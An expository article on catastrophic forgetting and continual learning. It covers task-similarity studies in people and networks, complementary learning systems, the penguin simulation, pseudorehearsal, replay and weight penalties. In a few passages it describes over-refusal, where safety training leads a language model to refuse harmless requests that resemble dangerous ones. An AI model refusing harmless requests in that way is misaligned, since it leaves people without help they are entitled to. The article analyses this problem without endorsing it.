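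Lumpers' accuracy fell by 0.06 when they changed to task B, compared with 0.21 for splitters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Lumpers were also better at inferring a plant's winter location when they had never received winter feedback on that plant (0.81 against 0.69). But they remembered the individual summer locations less well (0.60 against 0.67), so they were not simply more attentive. When asked later whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study, lumpers were right 75.5% of the time and splitters 90.2%.

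Varying the size of a network's initial weights reproduces much of this difference. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) explain in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* that a network with large initial weights already spreads its inputs over many hidden dimensions at random. It can learn a task mostly by adjusting its output weights, which researchers call lazy learning. A network with small initial weights has to build hidden representations that fit the task, which is called rich learning. In Holton and colleagues' Near condition, rich networks used rule B on their return with a probability of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for lazy networks. The rich networks were also far better at inferring the winter location they had never been taught (0.94 against 0.59).

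*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) describes a similar trade-off in linear networks that learn two tasks together. Training strengthens what the tasks have in common and makes their differences harder to distinguish from noise, so transfer between the tasks always involves ignoring differences.

Another possible explanation for the human result is that some lumpers still remembered rule A but concluded that the seasons now worked differently, since nobody said that the rule would change back. Their poorer memory for when they first saw the plants suggests that they had merged the two tasks, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Any interference may also have been temporary. The study took about 35 minutes, with the retest straight after task B, and Cox and colleagues found that retroactive interference in word lists can disappear by the next day.

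Holton and colleagues warn that initial weight size has no direct counterpart in the brain, and that they don't know whether lumpers in this task would also be lumpers in another. The networks were small and linear, although the main effects also appeared in simple nonlinear ones. These results don't show how strongly similar tasks interfere in a large language model.

### When separation helps

The obvious remedy for overlap is to give each task its own part of the network. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the plant task with recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves. It compares a single network of 50 hidden units with a modular one that has two separate groups of 25, one for each task's plants, and a shared output layer.

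With large initial weights, which produce many hidden dimensions, the two designs performed about equally well. With small initial weights, which confine the representations to few dimensions, the single network lost much more of task A than the modular one. The modular design protected task A but also kept transfer low. It also relied on the experimenters to send each plant to the right group of units, which in effect gave the network a perfect context cue.

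The single network's accuracy on task A fell most in the Far condition, where Holton and colleagues' networks had been safe from interference. Part of this is due to the measure, since using the wrong rule causes an error of 180 degrees in the Far condition but only 30 in the Near one. But the network also became more likely to use rule B in the Far condition. An earlier version of the study, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), reported the strongest interference in the Near condition but the same drop in Far accuracy. Learning a very different task can therefore still interfere with an earlier one, and the clean separation in Holton and colleagues' networks may depend on their simple design.

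Similarity can also do harm when people learn two tasks together. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people judged whether seeds would grow, using water and light for one kind of seed and position on a screen for the other. The two tasks alternated. People whose tasks had the same underlying structure got 60% right during training, compared with 67% for people whose tasks had different structures, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that alternating the tasks may explain why similarity didn't speed up learning as it had for Holton and colleagues' participants, who learned one task at a time. By the later test, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Brain recordings suggested that people had meanwhile come to represent the two tasks more differently.

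### Exceptions to a rule

A representation with too few dimensions can also hide a cue that is present in the input. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to classify eight drawings of bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions identifiable from the remaining features. Networks trained on the same sequences first learned the simple rule and represented the exceptions as if they followed it. At that stage, the rule and the exceptions conflicted in the networks' hidden representation, even though the inputs were different.

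Such a representation is hard to correct. A feature that the network has learned to ignore produces almost no hidden activity. Because a weight's gradient depends on the activity coming in, the gradients that could restore the feature are weak.

The order of teaching made a large difference. Everyone saw each bug equally often, but exceptions became more common during training for one group and less common for another, while a third group saw a constant mix. By the end, 65% of those who saw more exceptions later had learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 44% of the constant group and 19% of those who saw most of the exceptions early. Many in this last group gradually went back to using the rule alone as the exceptions disappeared from training.

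The networks that trained on most of the exceptions early also did worst on them. Rubruck and colleagues retrained all the networks with 48 extra trials at the end, a quarter of them exceptions. After this short period of mixed training, the early-exception networks no longer did worse than those trained on a constant mixture.

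## Complementary learning systems

Mixed training works only if the learner keeps seeing old examples while it learns new ones, and animals rarely get that chance. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and needs to learn from that single encounter to avoid the place. If its brain recorded the encounter by making large changes to shared connections, the animal might lose some of what it knew about less dangerous species.

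McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals avoid catastrophic interference by having two memory systems. One quickly learns the details of single events, and the other slowly learns what many events have in common. The proposal built on David Marr's work from 1971 and responded to McCloskey and Cohen and to Ratcliff. While other researchers were trying to rid networks of catastrophic interference, McClelland and colleagues treated it as a clue to why the brain has a separate system for new memories.

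### Two stores

The slow system is the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which handles perception, language and general knowledge. Every experience produces a pattern of activity there and slightly changes the connections between the active cells. Similar experiences produce overlapping patterns, so what an animal learns about one bird carries over to other birds. But one experience changes the cortex too little to support recall of an arbitrary combination, such as two unrelated words.

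The fast system is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and some of the areas around it. It receives a compressed version of the cortical pattern and represents it with a few active cells, each of which responds to a particular combination of features. This makes the representations of similar events less alike, which researchers call pattern separation.

Kumaran and colleagues illustrate the idea with five input units and ten units that each represent a pair of inputs. Suppose one event activates inputs A, B and C, and another activates A, B and D. The events share two of their three active inputs but only one of their three active pair units, because the first activates AB, AC and BC and the second activates AB, AD and BD. Large changes to the connections of one event's pair units therefore do less damage to the memory of the other. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the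 hippocampus most closely associated with pattern separation, only about 0.5% to 1% of cells are active at once.

The hippocampus also strengthens the connections among the cells that are active during an event. When part of the pattern returns, for instance because the animal sees the watering hole again, these connections reactivate the rest. Pathways back to the cortex then restore something close to the original cortical pattern, which McClelland and colleagues call reinstatement. Each reinstatement lets the animal act on the memory and also changes the cortical connections a little. After enough reinstatements, interspersed with other experiences, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

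Reinstatement can also happen during rest and sleep. Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored a new place tended to fire together again when it later slept somewhere else, but had not done so when it slept beforehand. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this activity reached the cortex. By 2016, Kumaran and colleagues could cite recordings of coordinated replay in the hippocampus and cortex, as well as experiments in which disrupting the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry replay impaired the formation of lasting memories in rats.

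### What hippocampal damage spares

The best-known evidence for two systems came from the patient H.M., whose surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain in the 1950s. Afterwards H.M. could form almost no new memories of events and had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation, but H.M.'s intelligence and older memories seemed intact. Patients with such damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, which fits the idea that the cortex and some other areas can learn gradually without the hippocampus.

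A simpler explanation for the loss of recent but not older memories may be that each event leaves two traces from the start, a strong one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and a weak one in the cortex that lasts. Removing the hippocampus would then erase most of an animal's recent memories and few of its old ones, even if nothing ever passed between the two stores.

A 1992 experiment by Kim and Fanselow counts against this. They put rats in an unfamiliar chamber and gave them 15 pairings of a tone with an electric shock. They damaged the hippocampus in different groups after 1, 7, 14 or 28 days, and returned each rat to the chamber a week after surgery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear the rats showed, although more time had passed since the shocks. A cortical trace that only faded could not produce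 this result, so something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus. Similar experiments with monkeys and with a different task in rats showed the same pattern.

McClelland and colleagues reproduced the rats' results with a small network that represented the cortex. The network kept training on 20 random associations, each once per simulated day, and the fear memory was added as a twenty-first. A schedule for repeating the fear memory took the place of a hippocampus, and the researchers adjusted the learning rate to fit the data. The simulation therefore shows that gradual, interleaved learning could produce the rats' curve. The researchers also assumed that the old associations keep recurring, though nobody knew where they came from. Two decades later, Kumaran and colleagues still listed several possibilities, including patterns that the cortex generates from its own knowledge.

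### Why the cortex learns slowly

The cortex eventually stores the memory, but McClelland and colleagues argue that fast learning would prevent the cortex from finding structure. By structure they mean any systematic relationship within or between events that helps an animal respond to new ones. One event can't reveal such a relationship, so the cortex has to combine many.

Part of the argument is statistical. Suppose that 80% of the birds an animal meets can fly, and one weight has to learn this proportion. Each bird counts as 1 if it flies and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight moves part of the way towards the latest observation:

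new weight = old weight + step size × (latest observation − old weight)

With a step size of 1, each bird resets the weight to 0 or 1, erasing the effect of earlier ones. With a step size of 0.1, the latest bird contributes 10% of the weight, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. If the birds arrive in random order, the weight hovers around 0.8 and typically strays from it by about 0.09. With a step size of 0.01, it strays by only about 0.03. Smaller steps average over more experiences, which gives a more accurate estimate. In one model of the visual system that McClelland and colleagues cite, the correlations were so weak that finding the right direction for the weights took about 8,000 input patterns.

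The weights in a network with several layers also depend on each other. The best change to a weight near the input depends on the weights in later layers, which are changing too. Large steps can undo one another, whereas small steps allow the best direction to be recalculated as the weights change.

A simulation first built by David Rumelhart shows what slow learning can achieve. The network learns facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given a name and a relation, such as *robin* and *can*, it has to activate the right completions, in this case *grow*, *move* and *fly*. Each name has its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that a robin is more like a canary than like an oak. The name units feed into eight representation units, where the network has to learn these similarities.

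McClelland and colleagues trained the network on all the facts in interleaved order. After 25 passes, its representations were still essentially random, and the oak's was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. When the researchers taught it that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact with the old ones, it formed a representation of the sparrow like those of the robin and canary. It then produced correct answers about what sparrows can do and what parts they have, without being trained on either.

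### The penguin

The same overlap causes trouble when a new animal breaks the pattern. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts, repeatedly. In interleaved training, the researchers mixed them in with all the old facts.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused training, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim, but its answers about the robin and canary became much worse. It lost less of its earlier learning than the networks in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, but far more than it did with interleaved training.

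Interleaved training was slow because the network had to go through all the other facts between penguin examples and learned less from each one. Eventually, however, it learned the penguin with hardly any disturbance to the other facts. When a penguin example pushed the shared weights towards "birds don't fly", the next robin example pushed them back. Those changes cancelled, while changes that suited both birds accumulated. Over time the network formed a distinct representation of the penguin and adjusted those of similar animals to make room.

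Networks can handle exceptions in other domains too. Plaut and colleagues trained a network on regular and exceptional spellings together. It learned words like *pint* and still gave made-up words like *vint* their regular pronunciation about as consistently as college students did.

McClelland and colleagues also thought that focused learning could harm real brains. They report a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who found that highly repetitive hand movements made cells in the relevant area of cortex respond more alike. This change came with a loss of control over the limb. Practising a mixture of exercises reversed the condition in monkeys and people. The parallel is striking, but a movement disorder is quite different from forgetting facts about robins. Interleaving is also not always the best schedule for human learners, who sometimes learn two rules better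 in separate blocks.

### New facts that fit old knowledge

The original theory implied that the cortex would need a long time to absorb any new fact. In 2007, Tse and colleagues found a case where it took at most two days. They trained rats in an arena where the flavour of a food sample in the start box indicated which of six places held more of that food. The rats took weeks to learn the six flavour-place pairs. The researchers then replaced two pairs with new flavours in new places, and the rats learned these in a single session. Two days later, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. After recovering, these rats remembered the old and new pairs but could not learn any further pairs.

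This learning depended on existing knowledge. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats did not improve after one exposure to new pairs. A second study in 2011 found that learning new pairs in the familiar arena activated genes associated with changes in cortical connections much more than learning in an unfamiliar one.

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, returned to Rumelhart's network to see whether it could account for this. The penguin had been an unusual choice of new item because it contradicted part of what the network had learned. McClelland compared it with a trout, which swims like the other fish, and a cardinal, which flies like the other birds. With focused training and the same learning rate throughout, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little harm to its earlier learning. The penguin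 again took many more presentations and caused considerable interference.

The reason is that the two animals require changes to different weights. Each new animal has its own input unit, and no other animal uses the weights leading out of it. To learn the trout, the network mostly needs to connect that unit to the representation it already uses for fish. McClelland checked this by freezing all the other weights. After 20 passes, every output for the trout was closer to its correct value than to the wrong one. For the penguin, this was still not true after 100 passes. Being a bird pulled the penguin's representation towards the birds, while the facts about what it can do pulled it towards the fish, so these effects partly cancelled. Learning the penguin properly required changes to the later weights, which all the animals share.

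Another measure divided the net distance the weights moved by the sum of their individual movements. A ratio of 1 would mean that every step went in the same direction. For the weights leading into the representation units, the ratio was 0.93 when the new animal fitted existing knowledge and 0.27 for invented creatures that combined the features of plants and animals.

McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks had shown much the same benefit from prior knowledge in 1993, and McClelland's analysis helps to explain it. The comparison with rats is less close, because the network learned about animals and plants, not places, and because the rats still needed a hippocampus during the learning session and perhaps for some hours afterwards. That would have left time for many replays.

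Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory to say that the cortex's speed of learning depends on prior knowledge, and that it has to learn slowly only when new information is inconsistent with what it already knows. If so, interference is mainly a risk when learning exceptions to existing knowledge.

### Replay and goals

Rare exceptions are also harder to retain. Hippocampal memories fade, and the memory of an unusual event may disappear before the cortex has learned it. Features that an event shares with many others survive more easily, because the cortex has probably learned them already. McClelland and colleagues suggest that this is why long-term memory tends to preserve the general outline of events and lose their unusual details.

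Losing the details of an unusual experience can be dangerous. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a child who has met many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one. If the cortex learned from experiences in proportion to how often they happened, one bad encounter would hardly affect it. They propose that the hippocampus marks events that are surprising, rewarding or threatening and replays them more often, so that the cortex learns from a sample weighted by the animal's goals. They support this with evidence that replay in rodents favours routes through places where the animal found a reward.

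Extra replay of this kind can go too far. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, a single terrible experience may reactivate repeatedly until it dominates. A milder example would be a child who comes to fear all dogs because of one. Similarly, safety training that emphasizes dangerous requests can lead a language model to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, a problem called over-refusal.

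### Rival accounts of the hippocampus

Many memory researchers doubt that the cortex ever takes over memories of particular events. Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, distinguish between remembering a certain birthday party in detail and knowing what usually happens at birthday parties. They report that patients with hippocampal damage often lose detailed memories from throughout their lives, while their general knowledge is relatively spared. Brain scans also show hippocampal activity when healthy people recall events in detail, however long ago they happened. These findings support Nadel and Moscovitch's multiple trace theory, which holds that detailed memories of events always depend on the hippocampus. Moscovitch and Gilboa acknowledge that Squire and others read the patient evidence differently.

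H.M. now looks like weaker evidence for the original theory than he did in 1995. In later tests, he had great difficulty recalling the details of specific episodes, even from the distant past.

Contextual binding theory, a rival from 2019, also gives the hippocampus a permanent role. On this account, the hippocampus ties the contents of an event to its context, such as the place, the time and the person's state of mind. Context changes gradually, so events close together in time have similar contexts, and memories of them interfere with one another. The theory explains forgetting by this interference, not by an unfinished transfer of memories to the cortex.

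Some findings fit both theories. For example, people forget less if they sleep after learning, which could be because replay during sleep trains the cortex or because sleepers form few new memories that could interfere. Proactive interference favours contextual binding, since a process that starts after an event cannot easily explain why earlier events make that event harder to recall. The available studies of amnesia also favour contextual binding, because they find that patients without a working hippocampus forget at normal rates over a night. If sleep quickly made memories independent of the hippocampus, these patients should forget faster than other people.

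The replay experiments are harder to explain with contextual binding. Its supporters regard replay as lingering activity from the original event, but some studies find more replay of weakly learned material, which we wouldn't expect if replay were only lingering activity. Disrupting hippocampal bursts also impairs later memory, but the disruption could have damaged the memory in the hippocampus itself rather than its transfer to the cortex.

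The division of labour may also follow anatomy less neatly than McClelland and colleagues supposed. Singh and Schapiro (2026) review evidence that the hippocampus extracts regularities as well as storing episodes, in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*. In the model they evaluate, one hippocampal pathway keeps experiences apart, while another learns more gradually and combines them.

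These disputes weaken the theory's account of where old memories are stored more than its argument about learning. In both rival theories, the cortex holds general knowledge, and repeatedly recalling an event can add to it. A system with overlapping representations would still need to learn inconsistent facts gradually, mixed in with old ones, whether or not the hippocampus keeps its own record for life.

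### An exception and a disagreement

McClelland and colleagues describe learning as a search for the weights that give the smallest error over the whole range of experiences an animal might have. This assumes that the range is stable enough to sample and that it contains either a right answer for each cue or a regularity that holds across many cues. In Rumelhart's network, for example, every pairing of a name and a relation has one correct set of completions.

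The fact that penguins can't fly doesn't break this assumption, because it conflicts only with the network's generalisation that birds fly. No training example labelled penguins as flying, and the penguin has its own input unit, which distinguishes it from the robin. Interleaving gives the network a chance to use that difference. Many harmless requests that sound dangerous are like the penguin. For example, the wording of the question about killing a frozen computer program is enough to determine the right answer.

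Suppose two teachers train the network on identical inputs, one to answer that penguins fly and the other that they don't. Interleaving their lessons would produce a compromise set by the mixture, as with the toy unit that had two targets for one input. Slow learning would not help either. In the running average above, a smaller step size would only make the weight a more accurate estimate of the first teacher's share of the lessons, and neither teacher would accept that value as an answer.

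The network did produce some compromises of this sort in the original simulation, where its outputs for the sparrow's untrained properties fell in between when the robin and the canary differed. But it did so because it lacked information about sparrows, and one more fact would have corrected it. The two teachers might agree on every fact about penguins and still demand different outputs. The fireworks request is closer to the teachers' disagreement, because people could agree on everything about who might be asking and still disagree about whether to answer.

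A fast store that keeps patterns separate could at least hold both lessons. Its memories include context, so a person can remember that one teacher said yes and the other said no, just as people can recall *rent* for the first list and *lease* for the second. If someone asks about the penguin without mentioning either teacher, both memories fit the question equally well.

If the hippocampus replayed the first teacher's lessons more often than the second's, the cortical output would move towards the first teacher's answer. For the lion and the aggressive dog, it is easy to say which experiences should be replayed more often, because the animal has a clear interest in not being attacked. But choosing how often to replay each teacher's lessons means choosing which teacher to favour. Kumaran and colleagues explain how replay might serve an animal's goals, but they take those goals as given, so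 someone would have to settle the teachers' dispute before replay could put the decision into effect.

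## Rehearsal and replay as remedies

McClelland and colleagues could mix old facts with new ones because they still had the old facts. Outside a simulation, the old material is often gone. In *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, French (1997) describes a handmade table in his grandfather's kitchen that he had not seen for 20 years. He still remembered it vividly, though he had seen thousands of other tables since. If remembering it required seeing it again, the memory should have faded.

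Remedies based on mixing differ in what they use as the old material. Full interleaving uses all the old examples. Replay from a stored sample, which older papers call rehearsal, keeps some of the examples and discards the rest. Generative replay keeps none of them, and the network produces substitutes. In each case, training minimises a combined loss:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on replayed examples

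The number λ sets how much the old material counts. Each gradient step now depends on the slopes of both losses, so it reflects any damage to the old material that the replayed examples reveal. The replayed share can often be small, because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* points out.

### Random inputs as reminders

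In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, a form of rehearsal that needs no old data. Ans and Rousset (2000) describe the procedure in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*. A network first learns a set of items, A. Before it starts on set B, the experimenter feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. The network then trains on B together with these input-output pairs, called pseudo-items, until it has mastered B. Before set C, the experimenter makes a new batch of pseudo-items, which reflects both A and B. In Robins's simulations, pseudorehearsal significantly reduced retroactive interference.

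Random inputs can protect a network's memory of the items it has studied. They rarely match those items, but the network uses the same weights to respond to both. Keeping its responses to random inputs steady therefore limits how far those weights can move.

In the toy unit with two weights, rehearsing pseudo-items preserves most of what it learned on task A but makes it less accurate on task B. After learning A, its weights were (0.5, 0.5), and training on B alone then cut its output on A from 1 to 0.5. If the pseudo-items are the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit's outputs for them after learning A are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Training on B together with one copy of each leads to the weights (0.3, 0.6). The output on A is then 0.9 rather than 0.5, but the output on B is 0.3 when it should be 0.

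The unit falls short on B because pseudorehearsal protects whatever the network currently does, including outputs it was never taught. Its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) were by-products of learning A, and one of them contradicts task B. This is less of a problem in a large network, which has more ways to change one output without changing others.

### Two networks that train each other

French gave the source of the pseudo-items a place of its own. His model has an early-processing network, which learns new items, and a final-storage network, which holds what the system already knows. The division follows McClelland and colleagues' distinction between hippocampus and cortex. To learn one new item, the system goes through these steps:

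1. The early-processing network takes a gradient step on the new item.
2. Random inputs pass through the final-storage network, whose outputs turn them into pseudo-items.
3. The early-processing network trains on these pseudo-items too, and cycles through them and the new item until it has learned them all.
4. The system copies the early-processing weights into final storage, ready for the next item.

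French tested the model on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress. The networks had to learn each member's party from 16 votes, one member at a time, without returning to earlier ones. At the end, a standard network's output was within 0.2 of the target for about 40% of the members. The figure was 65% with five pseudo-items for each new member and 85% with 50. Forgetting also became more gradual, as it is in people.

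In a harder test, the networks first learned whether each of 20 mushrooms was edible or poisonous. They then learned 20 more, each of which differed from one of the originals in at most three of 22 attributes but had the opposite label. In this version, the early-processing network passed its knowledge to final storage through pseudo-items, because it is hard to imagine a brain copying its weights from one area to another. The system still got 78% of the original mushrooms exactly right and needed 43 passes to relearn them all, compared with 49% and 88 passes for a standard network.

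French used another experiment to argue that slow learning is not enough. A network learned 12 simple patterns and then two disruptive ones. Even with step sizes as small as 0.0001, it never got more than one of the original 12 exactly right afterwards. French presented this as a gap in McClelland and colleagues' theory, which seems a little unfair because their simulations did interleave old facts. But they had not explained where a brain would get those facts, and pseudo-items are one possible source.

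As French added pseudo-items, the network's hidden representation of cats also became concentrated in fewer units, much as it did with activation sharpening, even though no rule required this.

### Cleaning up the noise

Purely random inputs can be a poor sample of what a network has learned. Ans and Rousset's model also has two networks, but each has extra connections from its hidden layer back to its input layer, trained to reconstruct the input. To make a pseudo-item, a network reconstructs a random input and uses the result as its next input. After five rounds of this, which Ans and Rousset call reverberation, the input has moved towards patterns that fit what the network has learned. The system then pairs this input with the network's output.

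In the main test, one network learned 916 decimal addition problems and passed them to the second network through pseudo-items. The first network then learned 229 additions in base 8, where 7 is followed by 10. After each new problem, it trained on one pseudo-item from the second network. Its recall of the decimal sums dipped at first but returned to 100%. Without replay, it forgot a substantial part of them.

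The system also learned a less compatible pair of tasks. The network first learned, instead of decimal addition, an operation that keeps the larger digit in each position, so that 07 and 46 give 47. Without replay, learning base-8 addition then caused severe forgetting almost at once. With replay, recall dipped for longer than before but again returned to 100%. When Ans and Rousset removed reverberation, the pseudo-items were so noisy that the network could not learn base-8 addition, whichever task it had learned first.

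Replay can preserve old answers by preserving a network's responses to quite different inputs. To test whether reverberation simply recovers the original items, Ans and Rousset taught a network 20 arbitrary pairs of patterns and discarded every pseudo-item that was close to one of them. A second network trained on the remaining 12.7% of the pseudo-items still learned all 20 pairs perfectly.

*Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (Ans, Rousset and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to sequences, such as the steps in starting a car. Mixing self-generated sequences into the new training did not work, but mixing in isolated pseudo-items did, because together the items still reflected the order the network had learned.

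These were small networks with simple inputs. When the old inputs are photographs or other complex material, random patterns are a poor substitute, so later systems train a separate generator to produce realistic inputs. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* explains that a good generator is difficult to train, especially on material that arrives in sequence. Some researchers have stayed closer to Robins's idea. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (2022), networks whose units communicate by brief pulses alternate between new training and periods of noise-driven activity, which take the place of stored data.

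### Replaying what the new item resembles

Replaying all the old data for each new lesson takes a long time, even if it is all in storage. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, replay mainly the old items that resemble the new ones. McClelland and colleagues tried this in 2020 on a very simple dataset, where it needed 2.5 times fewer items per pass, but they did not find a similar effect on more complex data.

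Saxena and colleagues first trained a network to recognise eight kinds of clothing and then taught it boots. To measure similarity, they passed boots and the old items through the trained network and compared the average hidden activity for each class. Sneakers and sandals were closest to boots. Measuring similarity in a hidden layer matters because tasks can interfere even when their inputs have nothing in common, as happened with the plants in the experiment by Holton and colleagues.

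The researchers then compared five training mixtures. The table gives the percentage of new test images that the network classified correctly at the end.

| Training mixture | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| All old and new images | 54,000 | 93 | 88 | 84 |
| Small sample, all classes equal | 350 | 82 | 91 | 84 |
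| Small sample, extra boots, old classes equal | 350 | 93 | 79 | 80 |
| Small sample, extra boots, old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 94 | 91 | 84 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the idea because they have the same number of boots and the same total number of images. Weighting the old images by similarity raised accuracy on sneakers and sandals from 79% to 91%. The weighted sample also matched training on the full set, with about 77 times fewer image presentations needed to learn boots.

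Selective replay needs fewer examples because interference depends on overlap. A gradient step on an image of a boot affects how the network classifies sneakers much more than how it classifies trousers, so replaying thousands of trousers mostly repeats items it still classifies correctly. In an experiment with photographs, after further training only on cats, a network classified 59% of the other animals correctly but still classified 91% of the vehicles correctly.

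The method saves more presentations when the new class resembles fewer old ones. The network learned cars, which look like trucks, ships and planes, with about 49 times fewer presentations than full interleaving. It learned cats, which look like several kinds of animal, with about 31 times fewer. A larger network with 90 old classes learned a new class, trains, with about 95 times fewer.

A few dissimilar items are still necessary. Training on boots alone eventually made the network forget trousers as well, probably because a network that sees only boots can reduce its loss by answering "boot" to everything. The method also needs a store of old images to choose from. Saxena and colleagues suggest combining it with generative replay, so that the network would produce mostly old items similar to the new ones.

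### Other ways to protect old learning

Replay controls what a network trains on. Other methods restrict the network more directly.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. The extra term in the loss is

penalty = (λ/2) × sum over all weights of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

The method measures a weight's importance using the Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect the old task. Training on the new task requires the old weights and their importances, but no old examples.

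Importance is hard to estimate, and the usual version of the penalty treats the weights as independent. In the toy unit, both weights are equally important to task A. Training on B lowers the first weight, the penalty limits the drop, and nothing raises the second weight. If the penalty is about as strong as B's loss, the weights end at (0.25, 0.5), with outputs of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. A stronger penalty improves the output on A and worsens it on B by the same amount. The solution that satisfies both tasks, (0, 1), requires a large change in both weights at once, which this penalty discourages. More elaborate versions account for dependencies between weights.

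Distillation penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights. While the new network learns, its outputs on a chosen set of inputs must stay close to those of a saved copy of the old network. If the chosen input in the toy example is A's own (1, 1), the unit can reach (0, 1). Learning without forgetting, one such method, uses the new task's inputs, so it stores no old data. It tends to work when the two tasks have similar inputs, but otherwise the new inputs may carry little information about the old task.

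Pseudorehearsal and many forms of generative replay are kinds of distillation, because they use the old network's outputs as training targets. Replaying stored examples with their correct answers can correct the old network's mistakes, which distillation preserves.

A network can also reserve a separate module for each task, like the modular network in Korte and colleagues' plant study, and freeze it after training. If experimenters don't choose the module, the network has to identify the task from the input alone, which has proved difficult.

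| Method | What it keeps fixed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from a stored sample | Correct answers on the stored examples | Some old examples |
| Generative replay | Usually the old network's answers to generated inputs | A generator or a copy of the old network |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Important weights, approximately | Old weights and their importances |
| Distillation | Old outputs on chosen inputs, approximately | A copy of the old network and suitable inputs |
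| Separate modules | All weights in the old module | A module for each task and a way to choose between them |

Weight penalties work especially poorly when a network learns classes at different times and must later tell them apart. If it learns to recognize sandals one day and boots the next, no batch contains both, so it is never directly trained to distinguish them. Replay allows this training by putting sandals and boots in the same batch.

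### Catastrophic remembering

Replay does not cure catastrophic remembering, in which a network treats everything as familiar and so can no longer tell old items from new ones.

In French's example, a network with nine inputs and one output learns three patterns, each with the target 1, meaning "seen before". The easiest solution is a very large weight into the output unit, which makes the network respond with 1 to almost any pattern, old or new. Pseudo-items would make this worse, because the network would label nearly all the random inputs "seen before" and then keep training on that answer.

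Training the network to copy its inputs, as Ratcliff did, avoids this problem only while the network is memorising a few patterns. More rehearsal on a wider range of items makes it easier for the network to learn the general rule "output equals input", which works just as well for new patterns.

If every training example has the answer "seen before", a network that always gives that answer makes no errors, however often the examples are repeated. French acknowledged that his model had no immediate solution to this problem. He suggested, only as a possibility, adding random patterns with the target 0, "not seen before", so that the real items would stand out against them.

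### When replay can work

Let L_A be the loss on all the old material and L_B the loss on the new. Neither can be less than zero. Their sum therefore reaches zero only if some setting of the weights makes both losses zero. If such a setting exists, interleaved training has a solution to find, although gradient steps may not always find it. If none exists, training can at best settle where the two pulls cancel:

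∇L_B = −λ∇L_A

Raising λ then moves the compromise closer to the old material and further from the new. The output of the toy unit with two targets for one input shifted in this way, from 0.5 to 0.75.

The replayed examples must also represent the behaviour that needs protecting, because training minimises the loss on those examples, not L_A. Suppose a unit with three inputs has learned to output 1 for both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Training from zero gives it the weights (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). It then learns to output 0 for (1, 0, 0) while replaying only (1, 1, 0), which changes the weights to (0, 1, 1/3). The unit still outputs 1 for the replayed example, but its output for (1, 0, 1) drops to 1/3. The weights (0, 1, 1) would have satisfied all three examples, but no example in the training mixture raised the third weight.

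Anyone who checked only the replayed example would conclude that the unit had forgotten nothing. The same risk applies to methods that use the replay loss as a warning signal. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that increases replay when the loss on old examples rises, and notes that this method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on those examples.

A larger sample makes such gaps less likely. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a rehearsing network's guaranteed performance across all its tasks improves as it stores more examples. In practice, even a small sample often preserves performance on old items outside it, and this can happen even when the network has memorised the stored examples perfectly. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) suggests that this is because the examples keep the weights in the same low-loss region that training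 on everything together would reach.

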